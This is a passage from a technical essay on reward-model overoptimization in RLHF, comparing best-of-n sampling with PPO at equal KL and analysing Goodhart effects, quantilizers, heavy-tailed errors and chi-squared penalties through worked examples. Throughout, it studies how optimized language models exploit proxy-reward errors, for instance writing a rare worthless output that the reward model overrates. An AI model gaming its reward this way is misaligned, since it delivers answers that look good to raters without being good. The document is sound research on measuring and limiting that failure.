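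Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, go further and argue that the root-KL law is wrong. They derive an exact formula for the gain of the tilted policy π* with KL coefficient λ:

gain = λ · [KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*)]

The proof starts from the log ratio of π* to π₀, which is r/λ − log Z. Its average under π* is KL(π*‖π₀), and its average under π₀ is −KL(π₀‖π*). Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z and shows that the sum of the two KL divergences equals the gain divided by λ. This formula requires no assumption about tails.

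The formula is still compatible with a straight line. With standard normal rewards, both divergences equal 1/(2λ²), so the formula gives a gain of 1/λ, which is again √(2·KL). The straight line is a special case, and other rewards give other curves. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the true curve for a given reward model from base-policy samples alone. With 10,000 samples per prompt, on a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n stayed on or near the estimated optimum at every KL, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, fell well below it. With enough samples, a researcher can therefore compare methods with the estimated optimum instead of an assumed straight line.

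### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gold reward rises and then falls, so its curve needs a second term. Gao and colleagues tried various formulas and chose a different one for each method. In both formulas, R is the gain in gold reward over the base policy, and α and β are fitted constants. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

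The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β with a reward of α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the peak score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The bracket in the formula equals β there, so the peak reward is β exp(α/β − 1).

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
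|---|---|---|
| Peak position (d) | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |
| Meaning of α | slope at d = 0 | gold reward at 1 nat |

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to low-KL data and checked it at higher KL, but they had already seen the high-KL data when they chose the formula.

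The coefficients are not comparable across methods because the formulas differ. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for both, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gold reward of 1, while reinforcement learning peaks at d = 20, or about 400 nats, with a gold reward of 5. A lower β for one method therefore does not show that it is more robust, and comparisons have to use the peaks or the whole curves.

The reinforcement learning peak is also very sensitive to errors in the fit. In this example, raising β from 0.25 to 0.3 moves the peak from about 400 nats to 106, while the same change moves the best-of-n peak only from 4 nats to 2.8. An estimate of the KL at which PPO will start to overoptimize is therefore unreliable unless the run has already come close to the peak.

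### What α and β measure

Gao and colleagues relate the constants to two ways a proxy can fail. In "regressional" Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, so selecting for a high proxy partly selects for high noise. If the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the gold reward rises on average by 80% of any increase in the proxy. It therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. They interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the size of this effect.

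They attribute the fall mainly to "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimization moves the policy to responses unlike those that trained the reward model. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They interpret β as mostly measuring this failure. Larger reward models had a smaller β for both methods, which is consistent with larger models being more robust. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted reward models of every size, so only β varied with size.

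This reading is plausible but imprecise. It assumes that proxy reward is linear in d, which is only approximately true. For reinforcement learning, α isn't the slope at zero, and its value depends on whether KL is measured in bits or nats.

Mroueh derives the downturn in gold reward by assuming that the proxy overestimates gold reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to KL. The upper bound on gold reward is then a square-root term minus a term linear in KL. This bound resembles the best-of-n formula αd − βd², but Mroueh proves it for the tilted policy, and its two KL terms belong to different policies (one optimized for the proxy, the other for the gold reward). The result explains the shape of the curve only if the proxy's errors grow as assumed.

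The slope of the reinforcement learning formula becomes infinite as d approaches zero, whereas the ceiling on reward has a finite slope of σ√2. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails near zero. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes the problem, but its predictions at high KL were substantially worse. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and σ = 1, the original formula exceeds the ceiling only when KL is below about 0.04 nats, so the defect hardly matters for comparisons at the KL values developers use.

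### Adding up d over repeated rounds

Developers often collect new human comparisons on the trained policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that d adds up, so that k rounds of length d/k cover a total distance d. Adding the k gains gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

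Splitting the work into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the gain. Under these assumptions, each round can reach its own peak, so four rounds could yield four times the best gain from one round.

In the small-change approximation, √KL behaves like ordinary distance, so the d values of successive rounds add only when every round moves the policy in the same direction. Four such rounds of d = 1 reach d = 4, or 16 nats. If each round moves at right angles to all the earlier ones, the KL values add instead, and the policy ends at d = 2, or 4 nats. Bai and colleagues suggested replacing √KL with the length of a geodesic, the shortest path through the space of policies in the geometry defined by F, but left this as a conjecture.

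Experiments do not support a constant gain per round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models improved, so α and β were probably not constant. Gains in gold reward leveled off after about three rounds for most of the designs tested. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model, as Bai and colleagues had done, was the robust choice in these experiments, and under it the distances do not accumulate.

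### What the square root does to a plot

A fourfold difference in KL becomes a twofold difference in d. If one method needs 40 nats to reach a reward that another reaches with 10, they reach it at d = 6.3 and d = 3.2, so the first method appears to move the policy twice as far as the second instead of four times as far.

The axis also compresses large budgets. On a plot that runs to 100 nats, the first 25 nats take up half the width. Moving from d = 2 to d = 3 adds 5 nats, while moving from d = 8 to d = 9 adds 17. A decline that looks as steep as the rise before it therefore covers more KL. The fitted best-of-n curve is a symmetric arch in d, but its descent to zero covers three times as many nats as its ascent. Gao and colleagues label their axes with KL values on a square-root scale and use different ranges for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so points at the same horizontal position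 in the two plots have different KL.

Plotting reward against d = √KL instead of KL does not change which method wins at equal KL. Two policies with a KL of 9 nats both have d = 3, and each policy's reward is the same on either axis. The order of the peaks also stays the same. The square root does change slopes, apparent distances and how straight a curve looks, so it can make a method with high KL look less extreme.

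This holds only if the researcher averages KL over prompts before taking the root. A policy that shifts by 1 nat on every prompt then has the same d as one that shifts by 100 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the rest. Taking the root for each prompt and then averaging would give 1 for the first policy and 0.1 for the second, which could change which policies count as equally far from the base.

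### How preference data limits the useful KL

The formulas so far treat the reward model as given. Aouad and colleagues, writing in September 2026, ask how the achievable gain depends on the number of human comparisons, M, as well as on the KL budget, K. Their answer is that it grows like

√min(log M, K)

Beyond a KL of roughly log M, further optimization cannot help because the data cannot identify better responses.

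They prove this in a simplified model. A large universe of responses has independent normal gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses admissible. The developer sees M comparisons between pairs of responses and then chooses an admissible response for the prompt. The gain is at most

σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K is the sub-Gaussian ceiling, and its proof uses the same entropy inequality. The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible. The data carry no information about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the developer finds the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of N draws is at most σ√(2 log N). The limit also applies to direct alignment, because the developer may use the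 comparisons in any way.

To show that the limit can nearly be reached, Aouad and colleagues use all M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. A policy that draws about exp(K) admissible responses from this set and returns the highest-ranked one stays within the KL budget. For large budgets, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. With noisy labels, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win gives the same growth but needs more data.

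In the experiments, the 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and proxies of three sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion) learned from the labels. Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. They repeated the procedure with the tilted policy. For each setting they fitted a + b·f(M) to ten reward models, with several choices of f:

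| Proxy and labels (best-of-n) | R² for √(log M) | R² for log M | R² for √M | R² for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M. For the smallest proxy, the two were statistically indistinguishable, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. Paired tests favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The two forms are hard to distinguish because, over this range of M, a plot of √(log M) against log M departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its height.

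The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons. Every prompt contributed exactly 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000, and some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. The test responses belonged to new prompts, whereas in the theoretical model comparisons help only with the responses they involve. Real reward models generalize to unseen responses, and p is at best a rough proxy for this generalization.

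Aouad and colleagues did not train any policy and leave that to future work. The KL of best-of-8,192 is about 8 nats, well below the range that PPO runs often reach. The theorem also describes an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. More optimization against such a proxy never lowers gold reward on average. The law therefore predicts how high gold reward can peak, but not the fall that follows when a real proxy is wrong.

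Even so, the result affects how to read comparisons of methods at equal KL. With p = 0.01, the theoretical limit stops rising at about 3 nats for 1,000 preference pairs and at about 7.6 nats for 100,000. Suppose two laboratories run the same algorithm to 6 nats, one with 1,000 pairs and the other with 100,000. The laboratory with less data has gone to about twice the KL at which its limit stops rising, and its policy may look overoptimized for that reason alone. If the laboratories had used different algorithms, a reader might attribute the overoptimization to the algorithm instead of the amount of data.

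## Calculations showing when equal KL means unequal risk

Matching two methods on KL is a fair test of safety only if KL limits the harm that a flawed reward model can do. It does so when the errors are bounded. Call a response's error its proxy reward minus its gold reward, so that the average error is the proxy–gold gap, and suppose that every error lies in an interval of width M. Wahi shows that optimization can then change the gap by at most

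M · √(KL/2)

This limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, as does the one for bounded rewards in the previous section. For example, if errors lie between −0.5 and 0.5, any policy within 0.02 nats of the base policy increases the gap by at most 0.1, whichever algorithm produced it.

Like the limit for rewards, this one is uninformative above 2 nats. If the errors instead have tails like those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the entropy inequality applies to them as it does to rewards, and the gap grows by at most σ√(2·KL). Both results are upper limits, so two policies with the same KL can still have very different gaps.

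### How common a rare exploit can become

Suppose the reward model gives its highest score to one worthless output, which the base policy produces once in a million responses. Best-of-n can return this output only if it appears among the n samples. An output with base probability p appears there with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n·p. Best-of-1,000 therefore returns the worthless output at most 0.1% of the time, however high its score.

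KL sets a much weaker limit. The cheapest way to raise an output's probability from p to a is to scale down all other outputs by the same factor, which costs

a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log[(1 − a)/(1 − p)]

With p at one in a million, the KL is 5.91 nats, the same as for best-of-1,000, when a is about 0.478. (The first term is then 6.25 and the second −0.34.) So a policy with the same KL as best-of-1,000 can write the worthless output in 48% of its answers. The output's probability has grown by a factor of 478,000, but this adds little to the KL because KL averages the logarithms of such factors, and the logarithm of 478,000 is about 13.

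A tilted policy behaves this way if the reward is extreme enough. In the comments on Buck's (2022) forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, LawrenceC imagined a million normal sentences with rewards between 0 and 100, plus one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Sampling only from sentences that score above 99 gives a KL of about 4.6 nats and produces the adversarial sentence once in 10,000 answers. A tilted policy with the same KL produces it 38% of the time. Its other answers are hardly better than the base policy's, because a KL coefficient large enough to limit the adversarial sentence to that rate (about 7,500) makes a 100-point difference negligible. Capping all rewards at 100 would remove the problem.

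Limiting the multiplier directly is an older idea. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution's actions. It multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/q, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. For language models, the trusted distribution would be the base policy.

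| Policy at 5.91 nats | Largest multiplier | Maximum frequency of the one-in-a-million output |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 1/368 | 368 | 0.04% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Arbitrary policy | 478,000 for this output | 48% |

Every policy with this KL has a largest multiplier of at least 368, because the average log multiplier cannot exceed the largest log multiplier. Best-of-n's largest multiplier is within a factor of e of this minimum.

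These limits protect only against outputs that the base policy rarely writes. If the base policy writes a top-scoring but worthless output 1% of the time, best-of-300 returns it 95% of the time. Even a 0.1% rate of bad answers means about 1,000 in a million, which may be too many if each does serious harm.

### Why the location of the error matters

KL can also rank methods wrongly when no output is rare. Wahi gives an example with three outputs. The base policy writes each a third of the time, the gold reward is always 0, and the proxy wrongly gives the second output a reward of 1. Methods A and B can each either leave the base policy alone or move to one other policy:

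| | Probabilities after moving | KL (nats) | Largest gap available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.33 |
| Method B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Method A can move about twenty times as far in KL as Method B, but it moves probability away from the overrated output, so its gap never exceeds the base policy's. Method B moves slightly toward that output, which adds 0.067 to the gap, close to the upper limit of 0.082 for its KL. Neither method makes the answers worse here, because the gold reward is constant.

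In a second example, with five outputs, Wahi does find a decline in gold reward. The proxy gives its highest scores to two rare, low-quality outputs. As optimization increases, average gold reward under the tilted policy rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested, where KL is 2.7 nats. Best-of-48 has the same KL and almost the same gold reward, 0.41. Under best-of-n, gold reward peaks at 0.68 and ends much lower, near 0.10, but by then KL has reached 5.3 nats.

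Wahi then moves the proxy's largest error to an output that the base policy produces half the time. Both methods now lower gold reward from the start. A third method, a stand-in for changing the prompt, can reweight outputs only along one fixed direction. It ended with a gold reward of 0.60 when the errors were rare, but 0.04 when the largest error was common. Restricting how a policy can change therefore helps only if the restriction keeps the policy away from the outputs that the proxy scores wrongly.

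### Errors with heavy tails

For some distributions of error, no KL budget is small enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed rewards, which produce extreme values more often than any exponential distribution does. They pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward then rises by at least about c, because each of these responses is worth at least t. The KL is roughly

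(c/t) · log(1/probability of exceeding t under the base policy)

With heavy tails, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the base policy, so it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. Raising that probability to 1% adds about 15 points to the average error and requires a KL of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of an error above one million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 points with a KL of 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with a KL of 0.0003 nats could add at most 0.024 points.

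Such a policy has a very high proxy reward, but its gold reward hardly changes because nearly all its answers are ones the base policy would have written. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that optimization achieves nothing, though it need not do damage. They add that many other kinds of policy also score well, and that training may not find this kind.

Best-of-n cannot produce these policies, since best-of-1,000 raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to at most one in a million. But it may not improve the answers much either. Kwa and colleagues also study selecting responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward returns to the base policy's level as the threshold rises, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error.

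By contrast, if gold reward and error are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty raises gold reward without limit, provided gold reward has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. Scores looked approximately normal in most tests, including one on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence they found in 1% of its answers would be 13 nats from the base policy and would gain only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed a heavy tail.

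Light tails do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on gold reward. They give an example in which gold reward is standard normal and the proxy is exact, except for responses within 1 point of the average. There it has an unbiased normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come from mediocre responses with lucky errors, and selecting harder on the proxy never takes average gold reward above 1 in the limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses, selection still favors the better ones.)

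### A penalty that follows the reward model's error

Developers can measure a reward model's mean squared error ε² on samples from the base policy, but they need to know its error on the optimized policy π. The average error under π equals the average, over the base policy's responses, of the error times the density ratio π/π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most

√(C · ε²)

where C is the average of π/π₀ over responses from π. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call C a coverage coefficient because it is large when π favors responses that the base policy seldom produces. It equals one plus twice their version of the chi-squared divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio and C averages the ratio itself, so C reacts far more strongly to a large increase in a rare output.

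Suppose a reward model is exact except that it overrates the one-in-a-million output by 10 points, so its root-mean-square error on base samples is only 0.01. The policy that writes this output 48% of the time has a C of about 228,000, which limits its average error to 4.8, and its actual average error is also 4.8. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 has the same KL, but its C is n²/(2n − 1), or about 500. This limits its average error to 0.22, and its actual average error is at most 0.01.

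Huang and colleagues propose adding a chi-squared divergence penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards have a range R, a KL penalty alone lets the optimal policy multiply an output's probability by up to about exp(R/β). With the added penalty, the largest multiplier grows only in proportion to R/β. When R/β is 10, the limit is about 22,000 with KL alone and about 10 with both penalties, ignoring constants. Their algorithm, χPO, adds this penalty by changing one line of DPO.

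They illustrate the benefit with four responses. With 100 preference pairs, the numbers are as follows. The base policy gives a safe response half the time, with a gold reward of 0.5. Two others, each with a probability of 0.5%, have gold rewards of 1 and 0, and a fourth response, which makes up the rest, is worthless. About 13% of the time, neither of the two rare responses appears in the data, so the reward model may confuse them. If it does, the policies at β = 0.1 are

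| | Probability of the overrated response | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL and chi-squared penalties | 3% | 0.47 |

A larger β raises the KL-penalized policy's gold reward, but never above 0.42. At its best β, this policy is about 0.5 nats from the base policy, almost the same distance as the policy with both penalties. The difference in gold reward therefore comes from which outputs each policy makes more or less likely.

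Best-of-n has a low coverage coefficient, C, for its KL, but no setting that controls C separately. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) divides the shortfall from a good comparison policy into two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The other grows as ε√n, because C is about n/2. With the best n, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the best possible algorithm. At ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

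A new sampling method that uses a chi-squared penalty achieves the better rate, and its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy did not fall. But best-of-n also achieves the better rate if the comparison policy does not raise any output's probability by a large factor.

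Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue against measuring success by average reward. They use win rate against the base policy instead, and they measure reward-model error by how often the proxy and gold rewards rank two base-policy responses differently. On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can be much worse. The conclusion differs because a rare response with an extreme reward can greatly change the average reward but hardly affects the win rate.

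For the same reason, win rate is a poor measure of rare but severe harm. A disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one. The guarantee also requires a very accurate proxy. If the two rewards disagree on 1% of pairs, the error term at n = 64 is at least 0.64, while win rates range only from 0 to 1.

Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n overoptimizes when n is too large. To avoid this, they draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/M. As N grows, this method approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M, so extra samples no longer increase the largest multiplier.

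### Thirty nats of training or best-of-exp(30)

In the comments on Buck's post, davidad also argued that reinforcement learning is more dangerous than best-of-n at the same KL. In ordinary text, answers that impress raters also tend to be sound. Best-of-n preserves this correlation because it chooses among answers from the base policy, but reinforcement learning can make answers more impressive without making them sounder. Applying this argument, Erik Jenner wrote that 30 nats of reinforcement learning could be worse than the same amount of optimization from best-of-exp(30), because reinforcement learning might find a different way to reach the same score.

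Buck was not convinced, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at the tilted policy, which also reweights the base policy's own answers. Determining which method suffers more from errors in the score requires further assumptions about how the score and true quality vary together. LawrenceC added that the comparison is unrealistic, because reinforcement learning often finds sentences 30 nats from the base distribution, but nobody will draw exp(30), or about 10 trillion, samples per prompt. He also thought that best-of-exp(30) was "not clearly safe either". Jenner had earlier suggested that filtering may seem safer only because people never filter hard enough.

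Jenner illustrated his point with two correlated normal variables, X for the score and Y for quality. Suppose their correlation is 0.5. At 5.91 nats, the possibilities are

| Policy | Average X | Average Y |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| Tilted policy | 3.44 | 1.72 |
| Shift in X alone | 2.98 | 0 |

Shifting X alone, the outcome davidad feared, leaves quality unchanged. It also uses KL inefficiently because it breaks a correlation in the base policy, so training that reached the KL-regularized optimum would never produce it. Equal KL therefore allows Jenner's bad outcome only if training falls short of the optimum Buck had in mind.

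Sam Marks gave an example in which training does more harm than filtering the original model's answers. Training can only change how much the model relies on three fixed abilities: one makes answers both true and persuasive, one makes them only true, and one makes them only persuasive. If the third is the most persuasive, training makes the model rely on it entirely, and truthfulness falls to zero. Filtering would have raised both qualities. Paul Christiano replied that the result depends on the example's model being unable to represent the tilted policy. Marks doubted that the example explains the overoptimization seen in practice, because best-of-n overoptimizes too.

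### One example on every axis

The following example is simple enough to calculate exactly and still gives different winners on different axes. Under the base policy, a response's proxy reward P follows a standard normal distribution. Its gold reward is

P − (P² − 1)/3

The base policy therefore has an average gold reward of 0. The best responses have a proxy reward of 1.5 and a gold reward of 1.08. Responses with a proxy reward above 3.3 have a negative gold reward.

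A trained policy shifts the average of P from 0 to m without changing its spread, which adds m²/2 nats of KL. Changes that affect neither reward add another 3m²/2 nats, so the total KL is 2m², of which only a quarter comes from raising the proxy.

For any policy under which P has mean m and variance v, the average gold reward is

m − (m² + v − 1)/3

The trained policy keeps v = 1, so its gold reward is m − m²/3. For best-of-16, m is 1.766 and v is 0.295. For best-of-1,000 they are 3.241 and 0.123. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

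| Held equal | Policy | KL (nats) | Proxy | Gold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 1.8 | Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| | Trained | 1.84 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| KL of 5.9 | Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 0.03 | 3.21 |
| | Trained | 5.91 | 1.72 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Proxy of 3.24 | Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 0.03 | 3.21 |
| | Trained | 21.0 | 3.24 | −0.26 | 3.50 |
| One sample per prompt | Best-of-1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
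| | Trained | 5.91 | 1.72 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

At 1.8 nats, best-of-16 has the higher gold reward because its average proxy reward is close to the ideal of 1.5. Most of the trained policy's KL comes from changes that don't raise the proxy reward, so its average is only 0.96. At 5.9 nats, the trained policy has the higher gold reward because those same changes have kept its average proxy reward just above the ideal, while best-of-1,000 has gone far beyond it. The two methods have equal gold reward at about 3.4 nats, or n of about 80.

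The trained policy's gold reward peaks at a KL of 4.5 nats, and best-of-n's at about 1.6. A developer who went somewhat past the peak would therefore lose less gold reward with the trained policy than with best-of-n. But the trained policy's maximum gold reward is only 0.75, compared with 0.97 for best-of-n.

At equal proxy reward, best-of-n always has the higher gold reward. The two averages of P are the same, so the difference in gold reward comes only from the spread and equals (1 − v)/3. The trained policy produces more responses with extreme proxy rewards, where gold reward falls fastest. Its wasted KL does not affect this comparison.

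At 1.8 nats, which policy looks safer depends on whether safety is judged by the gap or by gold reward. The trained policy has the smaller gap because it has raised the proxy less, but its answers are worse.

At one sample per prompt, best-of-n is the base policy, so the trained policy scores higher at either of the two KL values. At 21 nats, it would score lower than even the base policy. If we also count the completions used in training, best-of-n gets more samples per prompt. Suppose that training to the 4.5-nat peak takes 2 million completions, as many as Ziegler and colleagues used. If the model then answers a million prompts, the total of 3 million completions would be enough for best-of-3, which has a gold reward of 0.75, the same as the trained policy. Best-of-n scores higher than the trained policy if there are fewer prompts and lower if there are more. If we match compute instead,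 and each training completion takes three times as much as an ordinary one because of the updates, the break-even point moves to 3 million prompts.

The reversal between 1.8 and 5.9 nats depends on two features of the example. First, gold reward peaks early enough that best-of-1,000 is past the peak. If the formula divided P² − 1 by 10 instead of 3, best-of-1,000 would still have the higher gold reward at 5.9 nats, 2.28 against the trained policy's 1.42. Second, the trained policy uses only part of its KL to raise the proxy. If it used all of it, its gold reward would be 0.69 at 1.8 nats and −0.50 at 5.9, and it would lose to best-of-n at both. The trained policy wins at 5.9 nats as long as it uses no more than about 75% of its KL to raise the proxy.

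The coverage coefficient C does not predict this result. If the wasted KL also consists of shifts in normal variables, C at 5.9 nats is about 136,000 for the trained policy and 500 for best-of-1,000. The trained policy is therefore much more exposed to rare, large errors, but the proxy in this example has none. Its errors grow smoothly with P, and best-of-1,000 raises P further.

The example also assumes that the changes accounting for 4.4 of the trained policy's 5.9 nats of KL affect neither reward. If those changes lowered gold reward by as little as 0.16 per nat, the policy would lose its advantage over best-of-1,000.

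## The experiment that compared best-of-n with PPO directly

In the example above, the winner at equal KL depended on how early gold reward peaks and how much of the trained policy's KL goes into raising the proxy. Neither can be calculated for a real language model. In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n and PPO against the same reward models and measured how gold reward changed.

### Design

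The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations, and the prompts were InstructGPT's broad mix of instructions. The policy generated pairs of responses, and the label always favored the one that the 6-billion-parameter gold model scored higher. The labels therefore contained no noise, unlike human ones. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons, held back 10% for testing, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two even smaller proxies that hardly beat chance.

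The amount of data also limited the proxies. Proxies of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four times as many fresh comparisons improved gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it.

Both methods then optimized the same proxies. Best-of-n used up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and up to 60,000 in one experiment, which gives a KL of about 10 nats. PPO ran without a KL penalty and with mostly default settings. Because the starting policy, the proxies and the gold model were the same, differences between the curves come from the method and its settings. The comparison covers KL and proxy reward, but Gao and colleagues did not match the methods on samples or compute.

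### Equal KL

PPO needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to start lowering it. Best-of-n is therefore ahead at low KL. At higher KL, best-of-n passes its peak and gets worse while PPO is still improving. This makes PPO look safer, although it also overoptimizes once KL is high enough. On the fitted curves, best-of-n loses its whole gain by four times its peak KL, so a PPO run with any gain left at that KL has the higher gold reward.

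The true difference in KL may be somewhat larger than the plots show. Beirami and colleagues list this comparison among those that used the standard formula for the KL of best-of-n, which can overstate it. Some of the answers were only a few words long, so the error could be noticeable at n = 60,000.

KL worked much better for comparing policies trained with the same method. When Gao and colleagues optimized a 12-million-parameter proxy with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gaps between proxy and gold reward were nearly equal. The larger policy moved less in KL over the same number of PPO steps, so a plot against training steps would have made it seem slower to overoptimize.

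### Why PPO moves further from the base policy

Best-of-n only chooses among samples from the base policy, so drawing ten times as many samples adds at most 2.3 nats of KL. Each PPO update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that reached 1 nat after 100 steps would reach about 100 nats after 1,000.

The quadratic growth in KL fits updates that keep moving the policy in the same direction, since updates in unrelated directions would make KL grow only in proportion to their number. Most of PPO's extra KL therefore probably comes from changes that continue from one update to the next, rather than from random drift.

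Such changes can still use more KL than necessary. For example, suppose a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half under the base policy, beats 98.5% of the base policy's responses. A policy that always writes this response has a KL of 69 nats. Best-of-64 reaches the same average rank with 3.17 nats, because it keeps returning different responses. Without a KL penalty, nothing in PPO's objective discourages the policy from settling on one phrasing. Gao and colleagues did not measure how much of the KL in their runs came from such narrowing.

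The near-equivalence results of Yang and colleagues and Gui and colleagues imply that PPO used more KL because of how it searched, not because the goal of reinforcement learning requires the extra KL.

Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms, mainly because some changes use up KL without raising either reward. They stated in the preprint that such changes exist, but in the version published at ICML 2023 they wrote only that such changes may exist. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because the experiment did not separate these changes, which might include synonym swaps that the reward model ignores, from the rest of PPO's KL.

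The published version also describes the resource that the methods use as the square root of KL instead of KL, which does not affect the argument. In an online discussion, Gao and colleagues explained that they had used KL mostly because earlier work did. They added that KL puts a hard constraint on how much a model's logits can change, but it limits the change at best on average. A policy at 5.91 nats can make a rare output 478,000 times as likely, as the previous section showed.

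### Equal proxy reward and the two peaks

The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. PPO still had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, so it needed a higher proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward. Later, PPO peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

Which method is better therefore depends on how far optimization goes, even on this axis. Best-of-n gives better answers at a modest proxy reward, but PPO gives better ones near the top of its curve. A developer who could stop each method at its own peak would also choose PPO. The paper shows these differences only as curves, and it cuts off the PPO curves at a proxy reward of 1.6 for readability, so the comparison leaves out the most heavily optimized PPO policies.

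PPO's higher peak is hard to explain if PPO only reweights the base policy's responses by their proxy scores. Such reweighting doesn't change the average gold reward of responses with a given proxy score. In the example with normal rewards, best-of-n then has the higher peak (0.97, against 0.75 for the tilted policy), because it keeps more of its responses close to the best score. The experiment found the opposite, which suggests that PPO also changed the kind of response that receives a high proxy score, and that the gold model scored the new kind higher.

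A less interesting explanation is that PPO can concentrate its KL on the prompts where rewards vary most, which could give it a higher average peak even if it only reweighted. Real rewards are also not exactly normal.

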